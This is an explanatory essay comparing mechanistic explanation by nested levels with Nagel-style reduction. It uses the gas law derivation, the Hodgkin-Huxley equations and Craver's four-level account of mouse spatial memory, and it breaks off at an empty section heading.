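# Explanation by Nested Mechanisms, Compared with Reduction to a Fundamental Level

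## What do "mechanism", "level" and "reduction" mean?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they fit together. It also places the system inside the larger system to which it belongs. An old-fashioned room thermostat, for example, contains a strip of two metals joined back to back. One metal shrinks more than the other as the room cools, so the strip bends, touches a contact and closes an electrical circuit. This explains how the thermostat switches, but explaining why it clicks on and off every quarter of an hour on a winter evening also requires describing the heating system. The closed circuit starts the boiler, which heats the radiators, which warm the room. The warm air then bends the strip back until the circuit opens and the room begins to cool again.

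Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), distinguish mechanistic explanation from traditional reduction. In traditional reduction, the laws of a higher level are derived from those of a more basic one, and the most basic level must ultimately account for everything. In mechanistic explanation, each lower level accounts for a different phenomenon, and explanations at lower levels do not replace those above them.

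### Mechanism

Every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, which is whatever a system does that we want to explain. The choice of phenomenon decides what belongs to the mechanism. The metal strip is part of how the thermostat switches the heating on and the plastic casing hardly is, but the casing may matter a good deal if we want to explain why the click is so loud. The choice is not entirely free, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points out that the phenomenon has to exist, and that scientists often revise their description of it as they learn how it comes about.

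A part, or component, is something inside the mechanism whose operation contributes to the phenomenon. An operation is what a part does within the mechanism, such as bending or closing a circuit. Not every piece of a thing is a part in this sense. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher Carl Craver notes that a dog can be divided into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections. Biologists have no use for this division because it does not follow the boundaries between the dog's working parts.

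Organisation is the arrangement of the parts in space, in time and in their effects on one another. Rearranging the parts can change what the whole is able to do, even if nothing else changes. Craver imagines remodelling a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama, with every cell still there. Its mass would stay the same, because mass is a sum over the cells, but it would lose its capacity to process information, which depends on how the cells connect. Philosophers call properties like mass "aggregate", and they keep the word "mechanism" for systems in which organisation makes a difference.

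Two definitions of "mechanism" have shaped the discussion. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a termination condition. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The mechanism's coordinated working is responsible for one or more phenomena. The two definitions overlap heavily, since "entities" are parts and "activities" are close to operations.

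They differ in emphasis. Machamer and colleagues treat activities and entities as equal ingredients of the world, since things bring about changes only by doing something. Penicillin, for example, cures pneumonia through what it does. Bechtel and Abrahamsen prefer "operation" because the word draws attention to the thing operated on. Explaining how an enzyme works, for instance, requires both the enzyme and the substrate it acts on. They also worry that talk of start and finish encourages people to think of mechanisms as linear sequences, when a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to what goes on around it. The thermostat is an example, since a heating loop has no natural first step. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Machamer and colleagues allow for cycles and say that scientists idealise when they pick a starting point.

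Later authors have mostly settled on a less demanding definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "minimal mechanism". On this definition, a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. It no longer requires regularity or function, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once and mechanisms that serve no purpose.

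### Level

"Level" is more confusing because people use it for several unrelated rankings. Craver suggests asking what kind of thing each one ranks, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level. Four of the common senses rank separate things, or parts against wholes. A fifth, from David Marr, a pioneer of computational models of vision, concerns ways of describing a single system. The thermostat and the boiler are related differently in each sense.

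| Sense of "level" | What makes one item higher | Thermostat and boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Part and whole in a mechanism | It contains the other as a working part | Neither is higher; both are parts of the heating system |
| Size | It is larger | The boiler is higher |
| Stages of processing | It comes later in the flow of signals | The boiler is higher |
| Control | It directs what the other does | The thermostat is higher |
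| Marr's levels | It describes the task, and the other describes the procedure or the hardware | The ranking does not apply; each device has its own three descriptions |

The first row gives the mechanistic sense. Things at lower levels tend to be smaller, since no part can be bigger than its whole, but size doesn't define the levels. Mechanistic levels are also local, meaning they exist only within one mechanism. Craver's example is the hippocampus and the filtering units of the kidney. Neither contributes to the other's work, so the question of which is at a higher mechanistic level has no answer. For the same reason, it is wrong to say that cells in general are at a lower level than organs. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampus if it contributes to what the hippocampus is doing, but it is not at a lower level than a kidney. Ranking all cells below all organs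 fits the picture that Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam drew in 1958, which divides nature into six layers, from elementary particles up to societies. On the mechanistic account, the number of levels in a system has to be found case by case.

Stages of processing and levels of control mislead in a different way, because both relate things that lie outside each other. Neuroscientists call the visual area MT "higher" than the area V1 because signals reach it later, but V1 is not part of MT. Similarly, a major outranks a corporal but does not contain him. In such cases, one thing can act on the other in the ordinary way. Things of very different sizes can do so too, as in Craver's example of a five-millimetre louse that attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. But a whole overlaps with its own parts, and most philosophers hold that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so causation between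 mechanistic levels raises a puzzle that causation between things of different sizes does not.

Marr set out his three levels in *Vision* (1982). The computational level states what task the system performs and why that task is the appropriate one. The algorithmic level states how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other. The implementation level states what physical machinery carries the procedure out. A slide rule makes a convenient example. Its task may be to divide 8 by 2. Its procedure is subtraction, because

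log(a/b) = log a − log b,

and with logarithms to base 10 the sum is 0.903 − 0.301 = 0.602, which is the logarithm of 4. Its machinery is a pair of rulers with distances marked in proportion to logarithms. Nobody could open the slide rule and find the subtraction sitting inside the division as a smaller component. There is one object, and each of the three descriptions applies to the whole of it.

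Marr's levels thus differ in kind from mechanistic ones, and Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* (2017), explain why the two are so easy to confuse. The usual diagram of a mechanism shows the system at the top and its parts underneath. Write S for the system and ψ for what it does, X₁, X₂ and so on for its parts, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on for their operations. The diagram contains two relations at once:

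- S doing ψ, compared with a single part X₁ doing φ₁, is a whole compared with a part. Povich and Craver keep the term "mechanistic level" for this relation.
- S doing ψ, compared with all the Xs doing their φs in their actual organisation, is one whole under two descriptions. These are levels of description, and Marr's three levels are of this kind.

The distinction matters when we ask whether wholes can do more than their parts. A whole can do more than any single part. Two toothpicks, one stacked across the other, can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone. But a whole seems to do no more than all its parts working together in their surroundings. Once a mousetrap's trigger has gone down, its catch has slid and its bar has completed its arc, the trap has fired. We can't imagine a batch of traps, identical in every part and movement, of which only 30% fire. Povich and Craver conclude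 that the organised parts "exhaustively" constitute the behaviour of the whole, although they hesitate to call the two identical. The toothpick example therefore can't show that a whole has powers beyond those of its organised parts, because it concerns a different relation, the one between the whole and each part alone.

### Reduction

"Reduction" covers at least three claims. The first, about theories, is that the laws of one theory follow from the laws of a more basic one, given statements that connect their vocabularies. Ernest Nagel's 1961 version of this claim is the standard one. The second, about explanation, is that things at a lower level explain what happens at a higher one. Its modest form is that parts help to explain the whole, while its strong form is that only the lowest level really explains and every other account substitutes for it. The third, about what exists, is that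 a higher-level thing is nothing over and above its parts in their arrangement.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others. A biologist may be sure that a cell contains only molecules, yet not expect to derive a law of cell biology from chemistry. The same biologist may think that some questions about cells are better answered in terms of tissues. Laboratory scientists also use the word "reduction" for a method. Craver notes that the neuroscientist Eric Kandel uses it to mean studying a complex phenomenon in a very simple system.

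Much of the apparent disagreement among mechanists over whether they are reductionists comes from these different meanings of "reduction". Andersen, in *A field guide to mechanisms* (2014), calls the new mechanistic approach deeply anti-reductionist, because its supporters do not treat higher-level explanations as placeholders for a "real" microphysical one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen grant that each step down to the parts is a kind of reduction. This modest claim about explanation is compatible with Andersen's denial of the strong one. Mechanists also differ in how far they commit themselves on what exists. Machamer and colleagues set aside questions of ultimate ontology, whereas Povich and Craver hold that the whole consists entirely of its organised parts.

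### Where the mechanistic account came from

The mechanistic account grew out of problems with explanation by laws. In the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science took an explanation to be a deduction from a general law plus the initial conditions. Biology has few such laws, so, as Andersen recounts, either biologists did not explain anything or the philosophers had described little more than physics. Biologists themselves tended to write about mechanisms rather than laws. When Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched the titles of journal articles for "mechanism" together with "protein synthesis", they found 302; "law" with "protein synthesis" gave none. Herbert Simon had argued in 1969 that complex systems tend to consist of fairly self-contained systems nested inside one another, and in the 1970s William Wimsatt brought that idea into the debates on levels and reduction. Bechtel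 and Robert Richardson combined these ideas in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), an account of how biologists find mechanisms by dividing a system into parts and working out what each part does. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) then used cases from neuroscience to develop the treatment of levels and of what makes a part relevant to a phenomenon.

### Artificial neural networks

Researchers now also look for mechanisms in artificial neural networks, which are large computations made up of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and applies a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). These outputs are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what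 earlier layers have produced, so a "higher" layer is a later stage of processing and does not contain the lower ones. In the transformer, the design behind most large language models, many layers also have attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head computes how much to draw from other positions and brings in information from them accordingly. During training, a program sets the weights by measuring how far the network's output is from a target, calculating in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusting the weights, and repeating this over a very large number of examples. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but they do not usually specify what any particular neuron or attention head should do.

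## How does traditional reduction explain, and what does it ask of the lowest level?

Traditional reduction explains a law by deducing it from the laws of a more basic theory. The standard example is the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature. Air in a sealed tin presses harder on the sides when warmed, and physicists could calculate how much harder long before they could explain why. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann derived the law from the mechanics of molecules. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel used their derivation to work out the conditions under which one theory reduces to another.

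### Nagel's procedure

Some reductions are easy because both theories use the same terms. Galileo's law for falling bodies, for example, mentions nothing that Newton's mechanics lacks. The gas is harder, because the gas law mentions temperature and the mechanics of molecules has no such term. Leaving aside a few logical tricks that Nagel shows to be irrelevant, no valid deduction can end in a law about temperature if temperature appears nowhere in its premises. A reduction of this harder kind therefore needs four things:

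1. The laws of the lower theory. For the gas, these are Newton's laws of motion.
2. Boundary conditions, which specify the kind of system and its circumstances. The gas consists of a very large number of tiny, perfectly elastic molecules in a closed container, and they exert forces only when they collide. Nagel adds a statistical assumption, which is roughly that a molecule is as likely to be in one part of the container as in any other, and as likely to be moving in one direction as in any other.
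3. A bridge law, which links the missing term to terms of the lower theory.
4. A deduction of the higher law from the other three.

Nagel calls the third requirement "connectability" and the fourth "derivability". Connectability doesn't guarantee derivability, since a link between two theories' terms may be too weak to let us derive one theory's laws from the other's.

### The gas law

Nagel gives the derivation only in outline, but the textbook version is short. Suppose that N molecules, each of mass m, are moving about in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that hits one wall at speed vₓ bounces straight back, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. It returns after a time of 2L/vₓ, so its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L. The wall has an area of L², so this molecule contributes mvₓ²/L³ to the pressure, which is mvₓ²/V if V is the volume of the box. Adding up all the molecules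 gives PV = Nm(mean vₓ²). Since the molecules favour no direction, the mean of vₓ² is a third of the mean of v², the square of the full speed, so

PV = (1/3)Nm(mean v²).

This is as far as mechanics goes, and temperature hasn't appeared. The law that physicists had found by experiment is PV = NkT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant. The two equations match if we add the bridge law

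(1/2)m(mean v²) = (3/2)kT,

which makes the temperature of the gas proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Substituting it into the first equation gives PV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT.

For one mole of gas at 300 K, or about 27°C, N is 6.02 × 10²³ and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The bridge law gives each molecule a mean kinetic energy of 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 3,740 joules for the whole mole. PV is two thirds of that, or about 2,490 joules. In a 25-litre container, the pressure is therefore about 100,000 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure. If the gas is nitrogen, its molecules move at roughly 500 metres per second.

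The bridge law adds something that mechanics doesn't contain. Nagel argues that it isn't true by definition, because people could take the temperature of milk without having heard of molecules. We could redefine "temperature" as mean kinetic energy, but we would then need another premise, that thermometers measure temperature in the new sense. He thinks the bridge law may be either a convention that first connects the theory with experiment or a factual hypothesis, depending on how a physicist sets out the theory. It is a factual hypothesis if we can already work out the molecules' energy from measurements of viscosity or heat flow, because we can then check whether that energy is proportional to temperature.

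Nagel agrees that the derivation would achieve little if the gas law were the only result, since a sceptic could then suspect that physicists had invented the bridge law just to get it. But the same theory also yields other laws of heat, including the second law of thermodynamics. It implies that a litre of any gas, under standard conditions, contains the same number of molecules. Physicists can calculate this number from thermal measurements, from the jittering of particles suspended in a fluid or from the structure of crystals, and the results agree.

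Once the bridge law is in place, the gas law seems to explain nothing further. Mechanics, combined with the bridge law and boundary conditions, predicts everything the gas law does, and mechanics also applies to much besides gases. Bechtel describes this reasoning in a draft lecture, *Reduction and Higher Levels of Organization*. On the traditional view, he explains, we may need higher-level laws as clues to find the lower-level account, and may keep using them afterwards because they are simpler, but they add no information to it.

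Nagel denies that reduction shows the higher-level phenomenon to be unreal. If scientists found the physical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, they would have explained headaches, and people would still have them. He also thinks a higher-level theory can be the better research tool. Even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, he writes, gene theory might serve biologists better for studying heredity.

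### Six layers

Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), extended this approach to the whole of science. They sorted the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the bottom level must divide completely into things from the level below. They proposed that theories about each higher level would eventually reduce to theories about the level below it.

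Their notion of reduction is looser than Nagel's. One theory reduces another if it explains every observation the other explains and is at least as well systematised, which roughly means that greater explanatory power makes up for any extra complexity. They don't require a bridge law for every term, because if the lower theory accounts for all the same observations, we can use it instead.

Reductions of this kind are cumulative, so if psychology reduces to the behaviour of nerve cells, nerve cells to biochemistry and biochemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it absurd to expect anyone to explain a psychological regularity directly from subatomic theory. They needed only the separate steps, and they cited progress on several. Economists explained markets by the preferences of individuals, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed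 networks of simplified nerve cells that could carry out logical operations, and James Watson and Francis Crick's structure for DNA suggested how a cell copies its genetic information. Oppenheim and Putnam also argued that, since wholes form from parts that existed earlier, it is natural to expect the parts to explain the whole.

If the programme succeeded, a single theory of elementary particles would have to support every other science. Povich and Craver object to the programme's layers because different things divide into parts in different ways, so we shouldn't expect stars and starfish to divide into the same series of parts. In an example from Bechtel's lecture, mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, build up a difference in proton concentration across a membrane. The protons and the membrane work side by side as parts of one mechanism. But Oppenheim and Putnam's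 scheme puts them two levels apart, because a proton is a subatomic particle and a membrane is a large assembly of molecules, whose own atoms contain protons.

Few philosophers now defend levels of this sort. One reason, according to Robertson and Wilson (2024) in the introduction to their collection *Levels of Explanation*, is that dividing things into smaller things draws attention away from how the parts interact. An atom, for example, owes nearly all of its interesting properties to interactions among its constituents. This counts against the uniform layers more than against reduction, because a reductionist could accept that each system has its own series of parts and still expect every series to end in physics.

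### When the old law is slightly wrong

The gas law also has a problem of its own, which is that it isn't quite true. Real molecules take up room and attract one another. If we put these facts into the boundary conditions, the theory yields a different law, named after Johannes van der Waals:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = NkT,

where n is the number of moles, a reflects the attraction between the molecules and b reflects their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide in half a litre at 300 K, the old law predicts a pressure of about 5.0 million pascals and the new one about 4.0 million. In a 25-litre container, the two laws agree to within about half a per cent.

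So, for a real gas, what we derive is a correction of the old law. Paul Feyerabend turned such cases into a general objection. In his view, the terms of the old theory and the new one differ so much in meaning that the new theory doesn't reduce the old one at all but replaces it. Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, sets out Kenneth Schaffner's reply. Schaffner derives a corrected version of the old theory and then requires the correction to be small. If T₁ is the lower theory, T₂ the old higher theory and T₂* its corrected version, then

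T₁ + bridge laws + initial conditions ⊢ T₂*, where T₂* is close to T₂.

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. Schaffner is also more specific than Nagel about the form of the bridge laws. He requires each term of T₂* to correspond one-to-one with a term, or a combination of terms, in T₁.

This works well for gases, because the new law turns into the old one as the gas thins out. Winther argues that it works less well when the two theories are far apart, as classical genetics and molecular biology are. In classical genetics, a version of a gene is dominant if it masks the effect of another version. Schaffner proposes to match "dominance" with a combination of DNA sequences and the amino acid sequences they produce. Critics reply that dominance depends on many other things in the cell. If we rewrite classical genetics until its terms match molecular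 ones, the result may no longer be a small correction, but if we stay close to the classical theory, we may never find matching terms. Schaffner needs T₂* to be close to both theories, and Winther doubts that it can be when they differ so much.

### One phenomenon, many mechanisms

The best-known objection to Nagel's model is to its one-to-one requirement. Hilary Putnam, who had helped to draw up the six layers, argued in 1967 that creatures with very different physical make-up could have the same mental state, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other higher-level sciences in 1974. Povich and Craver give the examples of mousetraps, which come in many designs, and of the action potential, a brief electrical pulse along a nerve fibre, which different mechanisms can produce.

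A point from Nagel's own discussion shows why this matters for the derivation. Suppose every system with mechanism B shows phenomenon A, but some systems show A without B. We can then infer A from B but not B from A, so we can't replace "A" with "B" wherever it appears in a law, because the law about A covers cases that a law about B would miss. We could replace "A" with a list of every mechanism that produces it, but the list might be endless, and its items might have nothing in common except that they produce A.

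William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument relies on describing the phenomenon coarsely ("it traps mice") and the mechanisms finely (this spring, that bar), which makes one phenomenon seem to have many mechanisms. If we describe the phenomenon in equal detail, including everything that triggers, speeds up or blocks it, we may find only one mechanism that fits. Many of the mechanisms may also turn out to be the same if we describe them coarsely.

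This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Povich and Craver doubt that a single grain will always suit both descriptions. A kidney remains the same kidney over a lifetime while its material changes, so even one thing can have different realisers at different times. If we use finer descriptions to split a law about all action potentials into a separate law for each kind of nerve cell, each new law may be reducible, but we lose the general law we set out to explain.

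A reductionist can accept that drawback and settle for reductions that hold only within a limited domain. The gas example is arguably one. Space that contains only radiation has a temperature but no molecules, so the bridge law works well for gases but doesn't cover every case of temperature.

### Derivation without explanation

A separate objection is that even if a higher-level law can be derived, the derivation may not explain it. Povich and Craver repeat an example from Carl Hempel. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, follows from the conjunction of Boyle's law and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but nobody would say that the conjunction explains it.

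Oppenheim and Putnam foresaw a similar trick, which was to invent a property called "Tran" that an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explain the transparency of water by saying that its atoms have Tran. They ruled this out by allowing each level only the terms scientists normally use to describe things at that level. As safeguards, Nagel required independent evidence for the lower theory and expected a worthwhile reduction to lead to new or better laws.

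These safeguards rule out the silly cases, but they also show that deduction alone is not enough for explanation. Povich and Craver argue that the traditional model lacks an account of which facts are relevant to an explanation. For instance, we can often deduce what one part of a machine is doing from a description of the whole machine and its other parts. The deduction is sound, but it runs from the whole to the part, whereas reduction was supposed to explain wholes by their parts.

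A case from neuroscience makes the gap between deriving and explaining harder to dismiss. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They treated the fibre's membrane as an electrical circuit in which the total current is

I = C(dV/dt) + gₙₐm³h(V − Eₙₐ) + gₖn⁴(V − Eₖ) + gₗ(V − Eₗ).

Here V is the voltage across the membrane. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and everything else that leaks through. Each is a maximum conductance g multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage E at which that current stops. The sodium and potassium currents also depend on m, h and n, which vary between 0 and 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available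 at each moment.

Hodgkin and Huxley found out how m, h and n change with voltage by fitting curves to their measurements. When they solved the equations, they recovered the shape of the action potential. But nobody had yet identified the ion channels, the proteins that open and close to let sodium and potassium through. Hodgkin and Huxley had some ideas about what might be happening in the membrane, but they warned that the success of the equations was not evidence for these ideas.

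The equations explained a good deal by showing how changing flows of sodium and potassium could add up to a pulse. But they didn't explain why the membrane's conductance changes, and the deduction works equally well whatever the reason. Povich and Craver conclude that a successful derivation tests whether the proposed parts and operations are enough to produce the phenomenon, but isn't itself the explanation. On this view, mechanists can keep Nagel's derivations as a check on their work.

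In *Who's afraid of Nagelian reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend Nagel's model as the right analysis of how theories relate to one another. They argue that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are open philosophical questions. One could accept this and still think, as Povich and Craver do, that explaining a particular system requires more than a relation between theories.

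### Could a lower-level theory be complete?

Any derivation also needs premises, and Bechtel doubts that the lower-level sciences can supply enough of them. In his lecture, he argues that theories about small things describe how they behave in a narrow range of conditions, usually in relative isolation. To derive what happens in a cell, we would need to know how its molecules behave in all the conditions they might encounter there. Scientists usually learn this by taking their instruments to the cell and working with the people who study it, and what they learn was not already part of the lower-level theory. If we added every such discovery to physics, the result would look nothing like today's physics, and Bechtel thinks we have no idea what form it would take.

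Bechtel's argument is weaker for mechanics than for molecules in a crowded cell. He follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in doubting that we can use the laws for single forces to predict what happens when several forces act at once. But mechanics has a rule for adding forces, and engineers rely on it every day. Biochemists often have no such rule for molecules in a crowded cell.

His other objection is that the lower-level laws don't supply the boundary conditions. Newton's laws don't determine the size of a gas's container or the number of molecules in it, so we have to find these out separately. A few numbers are enough for a gas, but for a living thing we need to know how thousands of different parts are arranged. Bechtel argues in *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations* (2007) that this organisation "cannot simply be derived from knowledge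 of lower-level parts and their operations". Scientists often discover it by studying the whole. For instance, when biochemists tried to analyse metabolism as a straight chain of reactions, they sometimes reached a product that no similar reaction could break down further. One solution was to suppose that the product rejoined an earlier step, forming a loop. The Krebs cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy from food, is such a loop. Bechtel concludes that if essential premises come from studying the higher level, the lower-level laws aren't sufficient by themselves.

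Reductionists answer that these limits reflect gaps in present knowledge and could in principle be overcome. However biochemists discovered the Krebs cycle, it is an arrangement of molecules, so a complete physical description of the cell would include it. Nagel notes that physicists once couldn't derive the laws of chemistry from their theories of the atom, but then made steady progress with quantum theory. Oppenheim and Putnam accept that many phenomena can't be reduced to current theories, but reject the claim that some will remain irreducible forever.

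Philosophers remain divided over this answer. Robertson and Wilson report that many reductionists accept reducibility "in principle", while Cartwright and John Dupré argue that we have no evidence for it and some evidence against it. The answer shows that Bechtel's objections do not prove reduction impossible. But it also gives up an attractive feature of Nagel's model, that anyone could check a proposed reduction by looking at the premises and the deduction, because nobody can check a derivation from a future physics. Nagel himself thought it useless to ask whether one science is reducible to another without specifying the state of both at a given date.

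Mechanists can accept part of the reductionist's principle. Povich and Craver hold that if we knew all the relevant parts, what they do, how they are organised and the conditions they work in, we could tell how the whole will behave. The remaining dispute is whether the lowest level alone would then explain that behaviour, as the philosopher John Bickle holds for neuroscience and as Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument suggests for mental causes. In the gas example, Newton's laws apply to the molecules whether they are sealed in a tin or escaping into space, but the gas law holds only in the tin, so an explanation of the gas law has to mention the tin as well as Newton's laws.

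## How does a mechanistic explanation go from one level down to the next?

A mechanistic explanation goes down a level by treating what one part does as a new thing to explain. The thermostat's strip, for example, bends because one of its metals shrinks more than the other in the cold. To explain why metals shrink at all, we have to describe how their atoms vibrate, but we no longer need to mention the heating. Someone who knew only about the atoms could explain the shrinking, but not why the radiators had come on.

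### The procedure

In the lecture slides *Explanation in Neuroscience 3*, mechanistic research consists of taking a mechanism apart, working out how the parts fit together, and relating the whole to its surroundings. The way down, written out as a procedure, has five steps:

1. Fix the phenomenon, by stating what the system does and in what conditions.
2. Decompose the system into the parts that contribute to the phenomenon.
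3. Assign an operation to each part.
4. Recompose the system, by showing that these parts, with these operations and this organisation, would produce the phenomenon.
5. Pick one part, take its operation as the new phenomenon, and go back to step 2.

Repeating the steps produces a series of nested mechanisms, each one level below the last. The series "bottoms out" when the investigators take the operations of the lowest parts they have reached as given.

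The phenomenon being explained guides how a mechanism is divided into parts. Craver compares the anatomist Camillo Golgi, who stained nerve cells with silver nitrate, with Hodgkin and Huxley. Golgi would have listed a nerve cell's parts as the structures he could see under a microscope. Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to explain an electrical pulse, so they would have listed membranes, conductances and differences in voltage. Each list suits a different phenomenon, so neither is the single correct list of a nerve cell's parts. Since step 5 changes the phenomenon, it also changes what counts as a part from then on.

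Recomposition, or putting the parts back together, is the easiest step to neglect. Biologists often study a part by removing it from its surroundings, for instance by growing nerve cells in a dish or cutting a thin slice of hippocampus. Craver points out that the part may behave differently outside the mechanism than inside it, where other parts act on it. Investigators can check their account by recomposing the parts in an experiment, a calculation or a simulation. If the phenomenon doesn't appear, they have missed a part or misunderstood what the parts do or how they fit together.

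### Four levels of a mouse's memory

Craver's example is memory for places. One common test uses a pool of milky water with a platform hidden just below the surface. A mouse put in the pool for the first time swims about until it bumps into the platform. After some practice, it swims there almost directly. Craver's account of how the mouse does this has four levels.

The top level is the mouse finding its way. The parts of this mechanism include the hippocampus, several other brain regions, the eyes and the muscles. The eyes supply information about landmarks around the pool, the hippocampus relates the landmarks to a kind of map, and other regions use the map to steer the swimming. This explains what the hippocampus contributes, but not how brain tissue could come to contain a map.

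The next phenomenon to explain is therefore how the map forms, and the swimming is no longer part of what is being explained. The parts are now groups of nerve cells within the hippocampus. *Explanation in Neuroscience 3* describes two groups with different functions. In the dentate gyrus, only a few cells respond to any one experience, so two similar places produce patterns of activity that hardly overlap, and the mouse can learn to treat them differently. In the region CA3, the cells have many connections back to one another. A network with such loops tends to settle into a pattern it has already learned, even when the input is slightly different, so the mouse can recognise a familiar place. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls recomposed this network in a computer simulation and showed that it could generate maps. But the network can learn only if the connections between its cells change with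 experience, and the network's layout doesn't explain how they change.

The phenomenon at the third level is long-term potentiation, or LTP. A rapid burst of stimulation can leave a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, transmitting signals more strongly for a long time. During the burst, the sending cell releases a chemical called glutamate, which crosses a narrow gap and excites the receiving cell. The voltage across the receiving cell's membrane shifts, proteins called NMDA receptors open, and calcium flows in and sets off reactions that strengthen the synapse. This sequence can be described without mentioning a map. Craver notes that a synapse consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them, so it is neither a cell nor part of a cell. They form a unit because of what they do together, and such a unit has no obvious place in Oppenheim and Putnam's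 six layers.

The NMDA receptor is at the fourth level, where we can ask why it opens during a strong burst but not a weak signal. The receptor has a site where glutamate binds and a channel through which calcium can pass. When the receiving cell is at rest, a magnesium ion blocks the channel, so calcium can't get through even if glutamate has bound. A large enough shift in voltage drives the magnesium out. The receptor therefore lets calcium in only if the sending cell has just released glutamate and the receiving cell is already active. We could then ask how the protein changes shape when glutamate binds, and Craver says the explanation could continue down into protein chemistry.

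The receptor explains how the synapse changes. It doesn't by itself explain how the mouse finds the platform, but it is still relevant to the mouse's success. Craver's example of a pool team shows how relevance passes down the levels if we start from something the whole does, such as winning, and count as parts only the things that contribute to it. Eric's shot contributes to the team's win and the contraction of his arm muscles contributes to the shot, so the contraction contributes to the win. Eric's hair belongs to him and he belongs to the team, but his hair doesn't count as a part of the team because it contributes to neither the shot nor the win.

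Explanations are harder to chain together. To explain the win by the muscle, we also need to know about the shot, the table and the score. To explain the mouse's behaviour by the receptor, we need to know which synapses change, what network they belong to and what the rest of the brain does with the map. Oppenheim and Putnam's reductions are cumulative, but the steps in a cascade combine into one explanation only if we keep the organisation found at every level along the way, which an account of the receptor alone leaves out.

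Going down a level means looking inside a process rather than at the earlier events that caused it. Craver thinks it is a mistake to read the cascade as a sequence of causes, with the receptor acting first and the mouse last, because the opening of the receptor is a stage of LTP. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that my speaking a whole sentence does not cause me to speak its first half. The point is easy to miss because people use "LTP" both for the process and for the strengthened synapse it leaves behind. The receptor's opening does help to cause the strengthened synapse. But if an experimenter opened the receptors directly, the synapse would grow stronger without the burst of stimulation that normally begins the process, so the opening can't have caused the whole process.

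### When the whole is more than a sum

Recomposition would be trivial if the properties of a whole were mere aggregates of the properties of its parts. Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* (1997) gave four conditions that a property must meet to be such an aggregate. The circulatory system, Craver's example of organisation, has one property that meets all four conditions and another that fails them all.

| Condition for an aggregate | Mass of the circulatory system | Its capacity to circulate blood |
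|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, makes no difference | The mass stays the same | Circulation stops if a vein and a heart valve change places |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Without the heart, there is less mass | Without the heart, there is no circulation |
| Taking the system apart and regrouping the parts makes no difference | The parts have the same total mass in any grouping | Blood circulates only if the vessels connect in the right order |
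| The parts do not help or hinder one another | A vein has the same mass whatever the heart is doing | The heart can pump only the blood that the veins return to it |

Wimsatt calls a property "emergent" if it isn't an aggregate, and so depends on how the parts are organised. Emergence in this sense is compatible with reduction, because the parts and their organisation may explain the property completely, although the word often suggests something that science can't explain. Craver considers this emergence so ordinary that it is hardly worth mentioning. He contrasts it with "spooky" emergence, in which a property of the whole has no explanation in terms of the parts, their activities and their organisation. Suppose that atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, cells make up networks, and a mind emerges spookily from the networks. Craver argues that the mind would not be at a higher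 mechanistic level than the networks, because such levels exist only where parts explain wholes.

Difficulty in predicting a whole's behavior isn't evidence of spooky emergence. Craver reports that thousands of researchers had worked on long-term potentiation (LTP) for about forty years without fully explaining it, because so many parts affect one another. He thinks this reflects the limits of human beings and their models.

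True aggregates are rare. Even the mass of a sand pile depends very slightly on where the grains lie, if we take relativity into account. Most biological mechanisms combine some operations that nearly add up with others that depend on precise organisation. The current through an ion channel is close to the sum of the charges that the ions carry, but the opening of the channel depends on how its parts are organised. Wimsatt also warns that we easily see aggregates where there are none. An approximation can hide an interaction between parts, and a property that adds up when we divide a system in one way may not add up when we divide it in another. Organisation may therefore matter even when studying the parts separately gives good results.

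### Why expect parts within parts?

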